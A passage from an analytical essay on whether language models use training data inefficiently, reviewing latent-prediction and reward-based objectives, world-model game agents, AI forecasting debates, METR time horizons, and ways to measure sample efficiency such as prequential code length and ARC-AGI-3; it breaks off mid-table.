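These experiments measured how fast the need for data grows. Korchinski and colleagues warn that their runs can't show which objective needs less data for a given m, because the number of sentences also set the number of training steps. Also, the comparison network filled in blanks rather than predicting the next token, though the theory treats the two alike.

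Even in this grammar, some learners can predict tokens without wasting data. The rules of the five-level example fit into 1,440 bits if groups have three symbols (5 levels × 32 groups × 9 bits). By the argument behind Solomonoff's theorem, a Bayesian learner that only predicts tokens, and starts with all such grammars equally likely, would have a total excess loss of at most 1,440 bits. Averaged over 512 sentences of 243 tokens each, that is less than 3 bits per sentence. The extra data is needed to learn by gradient descent from token errors.

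Korchinski and colleagues list some ways real language is messier than the artificial grammar: sentences don't all have the same tree, clauses can contain other clauses, and the right reading of a phrase can depend on its context. For example, "I saw her duck" has two possible structures, whereas every group in the artificial grammar has exactly one parent.

The theory probably overstates the benefit for language because of two further differences between the grammar and ordinary text. A visible token in the grammar carries almost no information about the top of the tree, but a single word in ordinary text, such as "Ingredients" or "Defendant", can reveal what kind of document it is, so a model doesn't have to infer every level below that first. Ordinary text also contains isolated facts, such as a minor politician's birthday, which no hierarchy of synonyms will help a model predict.

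### Latent prediction in language models

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a second training task to next-token prediction. At each token, a transformer computes a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and uses it to predict the next token. During training, a small extra network predicts the next hidden state from the current one and the actual next token. The model therefore does better if each hidden state summarises everything in the text so far that matters for what follows.

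Predicting hidden states helped a lot on puzzles that need planning, such as Countdown, where a model has to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 33.1 percent with ordinary training to 54.8 percent when the model predicted one hidden state ahead, and to 58.7 percent with eight. But a model that predicted eight extra tokens and no hidden states got 57.3 percent, so most of the improvement at that distance came from looking further ahead.

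Another puzzle shows how next-token training can go wrong. The model sees a list of connections that form a star with several arms, and has to write the path from the centre to the end of a given arm. Only the first step is difficult, because it requires tracing the right arm back from its end. During training, the model always sees the correct earlier steps, so it can predict each later step by looking up which point connects to the previous one. Nearly all the tokens therefore train it to do this lookup rather than to plan. Ordinary models struggled with the puzzle after 200,000 examples, while models with latent prediction almost always solved it.

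On ordinary text, latent prediction gave almost no benefit. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and averaged their accuracy over eight language benchmarks. The ordinary model got 58.82 percent, and the two versions with latent prediction got 58.79 and 59.21 percent. Both of those versions predicted the next token slightly worse than the ordinary model, by about 0.03 nats. Teoh and colleagues call the gains modest and inconsistent, and suggest that larger models might benefit more.

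Predicting several tokens ahead has had similarly mixed results, though developers of large models have adopted it widely. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, lists DeepSeek's V3 and V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained this way. Its wide adoption is only weak evidence that it saves data, because it also makes a finished model faster by letting it draft several tokens quickly and then check them all at once. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) says that the method improves sample efficiency in some cases but does little for smaller models. *KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean and English model, compares multi-token with next-token prediction on the same 60 billion tokens. Multi-token prediction did better on some question-answering tests and worse on others, and the developers judged next-token prediction the better choice for small models.

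Teoh found one possible reason for the weak results. The signal that trains a model to predict a later token has two parts. One pulls the model's early guess towards the prediction it makes after seeing the tokens in between. The other depends on which token happened to come next, so it contains all the randomness of the text. Removing this noisy part improved next-token prediction at every model size tested, from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, compared with standard multi-token training rather than plain next-token training.

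The largest test of latent prediction in a language model was more promising. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, 2026) describes an 8.9-billion-parameter model from Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, trained on 5.73 trillion tokens. The model averages the hidden states of several neighbouring tokens into one "concept", predicts the next concept, and uses that prediction to help choose the next tokens. It reached the final training loss of OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary model trained on the same data, after 51.3 percent of the tokens. After the full run, it also scored 6 percentage points higher than OLMo-3-7B on a test of school mathematics.

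The new model appears to need half the data, but it is also larger than the old one and connects its layers differently. Compared with an ordinary model of the same size, it used 85 percent of the computation and only came close to the same loss. So at equal size, the reported saving is in computation, with no clear saving in data. However, the team says separate experiments show gains from both the concept objective and the architecture.

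All these models also predict tokens. Yann LeCun has long argued for learning mainly in latent space, using a family of methods called joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. They work well on images and video. In *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, Dinh and Vo (2026) trained a JEPA without token prediction on 100,000 English sentences, and its representations collapsed. Different texts ended up with nearly the same representation, which was of little use for other tasks.

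Their explanation is that a gap in a text can usually be filled in several good ways. "She ordered a ..." could continue with "coffee", "taxi" or "retrial". A network trained to minimise squared error has to predict a single representation, and its best prediction is the average of all three, which may not represent anything sensible. The network can also reduce its error by making the three representations more alike, which in the extreme leads to collapse, where every input gets the same representation. A missing patch of an image has fewer plausible contents, so the average stays close to the correct representation.

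This seems to contradict the result with data2vec, which also predicts averages and didn't collapse on the artificial grammar. The difference may lie in how the network represents the alternatives. If each filler has its own separate direction, the average preserves how likely each one is (say 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2). A network has enough directions to do this for a grammar with 16 symbols, but English has far more possible fillers than a network has directions, so their averages become hard to tell apart. Dinh and Vo's experiment was small, and they claim only that predictive learning in latent space has to keep the alternatives apart, not that it is impossible for language.

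Adding a JEPA-like objective to token prediction avoids the collapse. In *Semantic Tube Prediction*, Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) penalise a model when its hidden states stray from a straight path as it reads. They fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model with a billion parameters to turn English descriptions into search patterns, and with the penalty it matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning using a sixteenth of the training data. They say this violates the data term of Chinchilla-style scaling laws, but the Chinchilla law describes training from scratch, and this model had already read trillions of tokens. The result shows that the model could learn one narrow skill from fewer examples, which doesn't contradict the law.

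### Learning from reward

A more radical proposal is to replace most next-token training with reinforcement learning. In the position paper *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025), Han, Pari and colleagues argue that text mostly records the results of thinking and leaves out the steps. A model that reads "2 × 5 = 10" many times can memorise the answer, but one rewarded for producing "2 × 5 = 5 + 5 = 10" has a better chance of learning how to multiply.

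They tested six models from 2024 on programming languages that people invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. Brainf**k has eight single-character commands, and Befunge programs run in several directions across a grid. The tasks, such as printing a two-letter word or sorting five items, are easy in Python. The prompts included all the rules and up to ten worked examples, yet accuracy averaged only 12 percent in Brainf**k and 29 percent in Befunge. OpenAI's o1, which had gone through extensive reinforcement learning, did much better than the others in Brainf**k, but it still printed words correctly only 65.5 percent of the time and sorted lists correctly 1 percent of the time.

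Han and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is tied to the languages they trained on. That may be right, but the tests are poor evidence that next-token prediction is the cause. Most people who had just read the rules of Brainf**k would also fail to write a sorting program in it without running the program. The tests also can't separate the effect of predicting tokens from the effect of having seen millions of Python programs and few in Brainf**k. o1 began as a next-token model, so its lead supports adding rewards after pretraining at least as much as it supports starting with them.

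The paper makes three proposals:

- Train models to reason with rewards from the start, instead of first training them to predict text.
- Begin with artificial tasks that have a small vocabulary, and move to natural language later.
- Keep knowledge in an external memory and let the reasoning network see only a little text at a time, so that it has fewer accidental patterns to pick up.

The main experiment behind the first proposal used the game of Go on a small board. One program learned only by playing for rewards. Another first imitated games by top players, then learned from rewards with a penalty for straying too far from the play it had imitated. The first program won 66 percent of games against the second when the penalty was mild and 92 percent when it was stricter. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty the two could eventually play equally well, so the penalty caused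 much of the gap. They reply that language models need a penalty because without one they drift into gibberish that happens to score well. Developers have since trained reasoning models without such a penalty on problems with checkable answers, which weakens that reply.

In another experiment, they taught a small pretrained language model to recognise perpendicular vectors. Training with rewards alone raised its score on new problems from 89 to 93 percent. When the model first imitated bare answers and then trained with rewards, its score fell to 80 percent. This is a good reason not to fine-tune a model on answers that don't show the working. Both versions had already learned from ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining was a mistake.

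The strongest objection is that a learner finds out little from each attempt. A pass or fail result gives at most one bit of information. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the average is about 0.01 bits, however long the attempt. A thousand tokens of text contain roughly 4,000 bits. Many of those bits are noise, but even a few useful ones would teach a learner more than a pass or fail result does. LeCun made a similar point in 2016, when he called reinforcement learning the cherry on a cake that consists mostly of learning by prediction.

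The problem is worse at the start of training. Suppose a question has one correct answer that is ten tokens long. A network choosing at random from 40,000 tokens would find it once in about 10⁴⁶ attempts, and until then every reward would be zero. Go doesn't have this problem, because one player wins even when both play at random. Han and colleagues say that reinforcement learning from scratch on natural language is infeasible, so they propose starting with a small vocabulary. It isn't known whether reasoning learned that way would carry over to language, and the modest results from pretraining on artificial patterns aren't encouraging.

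There is also some direct evidence that reinforcement learning depends on what the model learned in pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that, in controlled experiments with artificial reasoning problems, reinforcement learning led to real improvements in reasoning only when pretraining had already taught the model the basic steps.

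Reward-based learning could still reduce the amount of human text a model needs, since the learner makes its own data, but it may have to make an enormous amount. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games by playing 4.9 million games against itself. At an hour a game, a person would need about 560 years of nonstop play to match that.

### Learning games from little experience

In model-based reinforcement learning, some agents need much less experience because they learn a model of their world and practise inside it. This is the best evidence that changing the training method can save a great deal of data.

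EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learned 26 Atari games from about two hours of play each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional tester with about two hours of practice scores 100, its median score was about 129. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program needed about 38 days of play per game, roughly 500 times as much, and did not score higher on this scale.

EfficientZero V2 predicts how its compressed representation of the screen will change after each action, and uses those predictions to compare possible moves. Removing the training signal for this latent prediction from the original EfficientZero lowered scores more than removing either of its two other main additions, so latent prediction was responsible for an important part of the gain in sample efficiency. However, the experiment didn't compare latent prediction with token prediction, and Atari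 games provide a score to learn from and a small, regular world that a network can simulate well.

Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the real game during training. It used 2,541 hours of recorded play to learn to predict compressed versions of the video frames, and then practised inside its own simulation. Getting a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 got one in 0.7 percent of its hour-long attempts, and did better overall than an earlier OpenAI agent trained on about 100 times as much video.

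That is a large reduction compared with other programs, but not with people. Playing for 2,541 hours would take a person more than a year full-time, and most players find a diamond far sooner. They also succeed much more often than once in 140 hours.

Byrnes objects to imagined games much as he does to repeated text. He argues that if an agent plays for two hours and then plays millions of games in its imagination, the imagined games should count in a comparison with people, because a person gets good without them. This is a fair objection to the idea that such agents learn the way brains do. It matters less for premise 3, because imagined games, like repeated text, use computation but add no new data.

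### Weighing the objective against other causes

For language models, changing the training objective has so far saved less data than changing other parts of training. With ordinary next-token prediction, repetition, stronger weight decay and ensembles cut the amount of text models needed by a factor of about two to ten. No new objective has shown a saving that large in pretraining when compared with an ordinary next-token model with the same number of parameters.

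But most of these tests used plentiful data, where the theory predicts the smallest benefit from latent prediction. Korchinski and colleagues expect latent prediction and token prediction to differ sharply when data is scarce and to learn the same representations when it is plentiful. Teoh and colleagues' language models were trained on about 77 tokens per parameter, nearly four times the compute-optimal amount, and saw far more text than any person does. The clearest gains came from the puzzle with 200,000 examples and the games with two hours of play. In the BabyLM contest, where text is also scarce, the best models fill in blanks as well as predict the next word, though their architecture also differs from that of the plain GPT-2 baseline.

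The objective is therefore a plausible cause of part of the gap, but nobody has shown that it is the main cause. The argument that it could explain a factor of 100,000 relies on a grammar much tidier than English, and on the guess that English has about ten levels of the right kind. Priors from evolution could also explain some of the gap, as could differences in how brains and networks learn from their errors, whatever they are trying to predict.

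There is also a much better case for adding another target to next-token prediction than for abandoning it. The latent methods that helped with language all kept predicting tokens, and the pure JEPA that dropped token prediction collapsed.

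## What sample inefficiency implies for AI forecasts

People who agree that language models waste data still make opposite forecasts. Steven Byrnes thinks a far more powerful kind of AI could appear suddenly and run on cheap hardware. Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks general intelligence is very unlikely within five to ten years. Patel expects companies to automate a lot of work whether or not anyone fixes the problem. All three can accept premise 3, because it leaves open how hard a better method is to find and how much a wasteful method can achieve with enough data.

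### A sudden breakthrough

Byrnes regards the human cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, simple enough for its design to fit in the genome. People with that design invented farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that a much better algorithm than today's exists, and he expects somebody to find it eventually. He guesses that it could learn to human level on something like a single gaming chip, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used to train language models in 2022.

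The brain's sample efficiency doesn't support Byrnes's claim about the gaming chip. A learner can need very little data but a huge amount of computation, as Solomonoff induction does, so Byrnes needs a separate premise about what the brain computes. One commenter objected that 100 trillion synapses, at one byte each, would take up 100 terabytes, while a top gaming card has about 32 gigabytes of memory. That objection assumes a synapse is equivalent to a whole parameter, which nobody has shown either.

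For the breakthrough to be sudden, unfinished versions of the algorithm also have to be nearly useless. If a half-working version could already do something profitable, companies would invest in it and everyone would see the breakthrough coming. Byrnes points out that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, and that simulations based on them have no practical use. That fits his premise, but it would fit equally well if the algorithm were very hard to find. He concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with large profits at stake, though he names a few inventions that people could have made years earlier, such as Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases.

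Another commenter gave a reason to expect the discovery fairly soon. A training run with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025. The commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 in five years, which would let many more researchers test ideas at that scale. Even so, the commenter didn't think these arguments alone justified odds above about 25 percent within ten years.

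### A long wait

Bouchard's main example of inefficiency is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of continuous play at ten minutes a game, and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard lists six unsolved problems, including data efficiency, continual learning, and planning at several levels of detail, and says language models have made no progress on any of them.

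This forecast holds only if general intelligence requires data efficiency. It does under Chollet's definition, but if general intelligence means broad competence, a model could in principle achieve it by training on an enormous amount of data. The forecast also assumes that the problem will stay unsolved for a while. Bouchard says progress in basic science is nearly impossible to predict, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a solution in three years, or who is confident that there won't be one.

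AI systems might also help find a way to learn from less data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says that AI companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve this problem. Bouchard dismisses the idea because people would first have to invent an AI that can invent things. Byrnes expects language models to be useful research tools, much as search engines are, but doubts that they will discover the new method themselves. The plan works only if a data-hungry method can learn to do research. Many experiments on training methods are quick to run and easy to score, which helps, but it's less clear that a model could learn from them how to invent a new kind of algorithm.

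### Spreading the cost of training

Patel thinks inefficiency often doesn't matter because a company trains a model once and can then use it billions of times. Suppose it costs $10 million to teach a model to draft one kind of contract and $5,000 to teach a person. If the model drafts a billion contracts, its training costs one cent per contract. If only 1,000 people ever need that contract, the training costs $10,000 per contract, and hiring a person is probably cheaper.

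A model can be worth training even if it needs every public repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer, because, unlike a person, it can be copied for everyone to use. Sample inefficiency therefore matters most in uncommon tasks, such as learning one firm's peculiar accounting system, and in work that keeps producing problems unlike anything in the training data.

As Patel says, how much work isn't repetitive depends more on the nature of jobs than on AI. He thinks even software engineering includes a lot of non-repetitive work, and would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026. If he's wrong and most valuable work is repetitive, AI could transform the economy without getting any better at learning from little data, because the cost of training data could be spread over many uses. The data would still have to be available to buy.

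### Skills that leave no record

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most skills there is no data from which a model could learn the skill itself. Programming is an exception because programmers leave behind their code, so a model that predicts code is practising programming. Negotiators and company founders leave behind only descriptions and advice, and predicting advice about negotiating isn't practice at negotiating. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He argues that even a thousandfold improvement in sample efficiency wouldn't help with such skills, because the model would still have no data to learn them from.

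He also doubts that companies could simulate the missing practice. Without contact with the real task, they can't tell whether a model is improving at it or only at their test. Even in programming, the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test based on real software bugs. Some information, such as what customers will choose, doesn't exist until a product reaches the market. Reed therefore expects that automating AI research inside a data centre won't quickly lead to superhuman ability at everything else, because companies would first have to put their models to work throughout the economy.

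This argument is convincing about what a model can learn before anyone uses it. Once the model is in use, sample efficiency matters more than Reed allows if the model has to practice in the real world. Suppose a negotiation takes a month and a company can run 1,000 at once. A learner that needs 100,000 negotiations to become good will take more than eight years, while one that needs ten will take a month.

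Reed replies that researchers couldn't design such a learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But as Byrnes points out, people learn to deal with contracts and rockets even though evolution never tested the human brain on either. A learning method can evidently work on problems very different from those that shaped it, though we can't infer from this how varied the test problems would have to be.

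### How much text is left

The same inefficiency could slow the progress of language models in general if developers run out of text. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated the stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and repeated use, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

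That is about nine times what DeepSeek used for its larger V4 model. By the Chinchilla formula, nine times as much text would remove only about half of the loss that comes from having finite data. A learner as efficient as a person would need only a few hundred million tokens, so the stock would be practically unlimited. The limit therefore comes from the method as much as from the supply. Albert Gu, who designs alternatives to the transformer, similarly says in *More learning, less data* that new sources of data are running out, and hopes that models will learn more from less.

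Developers have loosened the data limit in several ways, though it is unclear by how much. They can filter the web better, but the stock of text is still finite. They can also have a model rewrite existing text, which a forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists among recent advances. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* calls it a crucial open question whether synthetic text can keep expanding a training set without making the model worse.

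Reinforcement learning changes the limit more, because it needs problems and a way to check answers instead of more human writing. But it uses a lot of computation. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a model may have to write thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets feedback on whether its answer is right. Companies can afford this for programming and mathematics, but they still need people to write examples or grade answers for work that can't be checked automatically.

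In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, a senior employee at an AI company says he pushed back his forecast for general intelligence because reasoning learned on checkable problems didn't carry over to everything else. Many people had hoped it would, and he had considered this one plausible path to very fast progress.

### Wyeth's lost bet

In the discussion of his February 2025 post, Cole Wyeth made forecasts specific enough to be proven wrong. He didn't expect long chains of reasoning sampled from a language model to work well, because they would require goal-directed thinking that he suspected nobody knew how to train. He also couldn't imagine a model managing a project that would take a mediocre employee a week or a month. Nesov replied that developers could still increase training computation to about 2,000 times GPT-4's by 2028, and that scaling hadn't yet produced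 a negative result.

Later that year, Wyeth bet against Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* forecast, on how long a task AI models would be able to complete. Kokotajlo's side was that they would reach eight hours by 2027. The measure came from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a paper by the research organisation METR. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. These are some of METR's values, mostly for software tasks:

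| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first three values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

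Wyeth conceded the bet after the result for Opus 4.6, writing that Kokotajlo had "easily won". Before losing, he had written that he had underestimated how far reasoning models could scale, and that he had become more convinced that companies could reliably turn money into capabilities by training transformers. He also suspected that his expertise in AIXI was less useful for such forecasts than direct experience with the models. After losing, he thought that very short timelines were more likely than not.

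Wyeth's loss of the bet is good evidence against his view that these methods wouldn't produce models able to carry out long tasks. It provides almost no evidence about sample efficiency, because a time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how many similar tasks the model practised on. Two models could both have a 12-hour horizon even if one had practised on ten tasks and the other on a million. The bet also didn't test Wyeth's suspicion that models can't keep learning from one conversation to the next.

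A commenter had warned in 2025 that a model may be able to retrieve a stored solution template where a person has to work out a new understanding of the problem, and that nobody knows at what task length this would stop working. Template retrieval might explain the result, but it's hard to test from outside. If templates turned out to be enough for tasks that take people a year, the distinction between retrieval and new understanding would matter much less to anyone whose job consists of such tasks.

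The exact horizons are also uncertain. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the progress in 2025 fell between one and four hours, a range where METR had only 14 tasks. A commenter on *METR's 14h 50% horizon impacts the economy more than ASI* says the jump with Opus 4.6 was noise from a test that had become too easy. METR (2026) acknowledges that different ways of timing people could change the results by more than 25 percent. In May, METR said its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. But errors of this size can't explain a more than 250-fold increase in three years.

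### Where the gains came from

Patel thinks models have improved mostly because companies gave them better data on more kinds of task. If models had become much better learners, they should have improved even at tasks nobody trained them for. His *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes much of the progress on benchmarks to billions of dollars spent on experts writing questions and example answers for the skills being tested. Millidge compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which companies paid experts to put their reasoning into programs, and it led him to expect general intelligence slightly later.

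A small-scale Dwarkesh Podcast experiment combined training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and measured how much computation each combination needed to reach the same scores on fairly easy tests. Better data cut the computation 12-fold, and better models and training methods cut it 3.7-fold. In compute-optimal training, the amount of text grows roughly with the square root of the computation, so the 3.7-fold saving corresponds to about half as much text. That is a small gain for six years, given a gap of about 100,000-fold.

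However, the largest runs used about a sixty-thousandth as much computation as Chinchilla, and some improvements only help in large models. According to the podcast, much research on models has also made larger training runs possible, which this measure doesn't count.

Sample efficiency has clearly improved in one case, a public contest to train a small version of GPT-2 quickly. Entrants cut the training text needed from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion in about eight months, using the same dataset. A sceptic replied that the starting point was weak and that the entrants were mostly catching up with published methods, so an equal improvement to GPT-4 would be far harder. The cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen even more. It dropped 600-fold, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in 2026, according to Andrej Karpathy's figures (quoted in Willison, 2026). But that drop also reflects better hardware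 and data, so it doesn't show how much less text a model needs.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the saving in computation comes from better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes much of it to better data and to one-off optimisations that eventually run out. The comment that mentions rewritten text replies that, on a test of common sense, open models improved as much as they would have with ten times the computation, without synthetic data or copying from stronger models. But the models it compares were trained on different text, so better text could explain part of the improvement.

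Results on software tasks fit Patel's explanation fairly well. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks. For a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks, that would mean about six working weeks. The paper reports an earlier expectation of only about four times. Reinforcement learning works best on easily checked tasks, so we would expect a large advantage there if practice drives progress. But checkable tasks also let a model find and fix its own mistakes while it works, which could produce some of the same advantage without extra training.

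The same analysis contains some evidence against the idea that models improve only on tasks that resemble the tests. On randomly chosen tasks from inside AI companies, horizons are only two or three times shorter than on METR's tests, and the gap doesn't seem to be growing quickly. If models were improving only on test-like tasks, the gap should have widened as scores rose. But AI companies' internal work includes a lot of programming, which is also what they train their models on most, so this doesn't show that the gains extend to jobs that generate less data.

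## Experiments that could confirm or refute the claim

Wyeth lost his bet on AI progress, but the result didn't show whether language models use data inefficiently. Testing that directly is harder, because nobody has a second route to general intelligence to compare with next-token training. People are the only generally intelligent learners available, and they start with brains shaped by evolution, so studying them can't show how much language a learner starting from scratch would need.

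Failures don't settle much either, because anyone can blame them on scale. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate about AI forecasts, Tsvi counts models' need for so many examples as a reason to doubt that they have the makings of a strong mind. His opponent, Abram, agrees that models need far more data than people but thinks the cause may be the models' size or training details, and compares them to a parrot trained on the whole internet. Another participant objects that Abram could suggest a fix for every shortcoming Tsvi named, and that there would always be another shortcoming. Abram replies that developers can try again as often as they like. That may be true, but it means that no list of failures could refute his position.

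Some people conclude that nobody can know the outcome of scaling before it is done. They see no convincing argument that a training run of 10²⁹ operations would fail to produce a system that is clumsy but just good enough to develop a better method within a year or two. Nesov similarly replied to Wyeth that scaling hadn't yet produced a negative result.

Researchers can test premises 3 and 4 without building a generally intelligent system, because these premises compare training methods and small models are enough for that. For example, an experiment could measure whether one objective needs half as much text as another to teach the same skill. The result might not hold for larger systems, but repeating the experiment at several sizes would show whether the difference was growing or shrinking. Premise 2 may be untestable without a generally intelligent system, since it concerns what networks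 become when developers train them far enough.

### What a fair test has to fix

A fair comparison has to control for data, prior knowledge, computation and the target ability.

Both learners should train on the same text, because losses on different texts aren't comparable. If one learner trains on another model's output, the text used to train that other model should also count toward that learner's data, though BabyLM's rules don't count it.

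Two networks can start with equal prior knowledge if both begin from random parameters, but a person always brings some to a task. A comparison with people should therefore use material that is new to both the network and the person, and then estimate what other knowledge the person brought to it. Dubey and colleagues estimated this by removing the familiar cues from a video game.

A test of premise 3 should give each learner as much computation as it can use, rather than the same amount, because a method that needs little data may need to go through it many times. Each learner's settings should also be tuned for the amount of data it gets. The savings Kim and colleagues found on small datasets, for example, depended on much stronger weight decay than usual. Testing premise 4 requires a stricter comparison, in which the two networks also have the same size and architecture.

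Researchers should also choose the target ability before they see any results. Loss on ordinary text is a poor choice because next-token pretraining directly optimizes it, and a rival method might not.

### Total code length

A single test at the end of training doesn't show how quickly a model learned. A better measure of sample efficiency is total code length, which statisticians also call prequential code length. The learner gets its items, such as sentences or problems with answers, one at a time. It has to predict each item before learning from it, and the penalties add up:

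total code length = Σ over t of −log₂ p(item t | what the learner knows after items 1 to t − 1)

On a graph of loss against the number of items seen, this is the area under the curve. Suppose two learners each see 1,000 items:

| Items | Early's loss per item | Late's loss per item |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| 101–400 | 3 bits | 7 bits |
| 401–1,000 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Total code length | 2,900 bits | 4,100 bits |

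Early and Late both start at 8 bits and finish at 2, so they would tie on a test given after the last item. Early's total is 1,200 bits lower because it learned most of what it needed from the first 100 items, while Late took 400.

The name comes from data compression. If a sender and a receiver run identical copies of the learner, the sender can encode each item using the current prediction, and then both copies learn from that item. The message takes about as many bits as the total code length. The receiver ends up with the same trained network, so the sender never has to transmit it. This avoids the problem with Chinchilla's compression of images, where the model was many times larger than the data.

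Solomonoff's theorem gives an upper bound on this quantity after subtracting the unavoidable loss. The measure also suits premise 3 because a learner may reread old items any number of times before the next prediction without penalty.

However, code length doesn't separate learning from prior knowledge. A third learner that started at 4 bits and never improved would total 4,000 bits and beat Late without learning anything, so the measure is fair only between learners that start with the same knowledge. Common phrases can also outweigh rare inferences, as in any average, so researchers should add up the penalties only on answers to the target problems. A network that predicts its own representations would need an extra layer to turn them into probabilities for answers, and any data used to train that layer would count.

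### Changing only the objective

Testing premise 4 requires training copies of one network on the same material with different objectives. Yang, Yu and colleagues did this in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) and compared the networks with people.

Over seven days, 102 adults learned Brocanto2, an artificial language with a small vocabulary and sentences that relate to a board game. They judged whether sentences were grammatical and found out after each one whether they were right. On the first day, a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers also trained small two-layer transformers on the language. One predicted the next token, another judged grammar and learned from the correct answers, and a third did both. A fourth judged grammar but learned only from rewards.

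The networks and the people all learned their tasks. The token predictor wrote grammatical new sentences 91 percent of the time, and the network that learned from correct answers judged every test sentence correctly. The people reached 79 percent at best.

The researchers measured how differently each network represented the two sentences in a pair, and how differently the brain responded to them. If the same pairs are far apart in both, the network and the brain organise the language in similar ways. The token predictor matched the brain best, even though the people were learning from feedback. It uniquely explained a larger share of brain activity than any other network did, and it did better than the others in 8 of 12 brain systems. The network trained on rewards showed no significant match.

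Feedback mattered more for predicting differences between people. Early behaviour alone predicted, with a correlation of 0.27, how well someone would handle new sentences on the seventh day. Adding the brain signals that matched the feedback network raised the correlation to 0.43, while adding those that matched the token predictor did not significantly improve it.

These results are mild evidence against the idea that next-token prediction is unlike the way people learn. They are weak evidence about premise 4, because the study measured how closely each network resembled the brain, not how many sentences it needed. The feedback network's match with the brain also varied a lot from one random start to another, which may partly explain why it did poorly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fully isolate the effect of the objective, since the token predictor got no feedback.

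This experiment would test premise 4 if researchers also tested each network on new sentences at regular intervals and counted how many training sentences it needed to reach the people's 79 percent. They could count the token predictor as correct when it gives the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability, as in BLiMP. Training all the networks on ordinary text first would give them a rough equivalent of the language the adults already spoke.

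### New games without instructions

A different test, based on Chollet's definition of intelligence, is to put a finished model in an unfamiliar situation and measure how much experience it needs. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released a set of games for this purpose in March 2026.

The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the design. Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has a few keys, can click on cells in some games, and gets no instructions, not even about what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so that players could rely only on basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and the behaviour of other agents. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. For each level that a model completes,

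level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

with a cap on the credit for beating people. The human figure is roughly the median for those who finished the level. If they took 10 actions and the model took 20, it scores 25 percent, and with 50 actions it would score 4 percent. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, a model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 percent.

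Only moves in the game count as actions, so the time a model spends thinking does not affect its score. Like total code length, the score penalizes a learner for all the experience it needs along the way, but not for computation.

An ordinary person would probably fail some of the games, even though the foundation states that people can solve 100 percent of them. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for inclusion if at least two of them finished.

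Scores rose very quickly in 2026. The best model at release scored 0.5 percent, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives 30.2 percent for that Anthropic model in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different scores for OpenAI's September model:

| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% |
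| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning as well, with long histories condensed | 99.9% |

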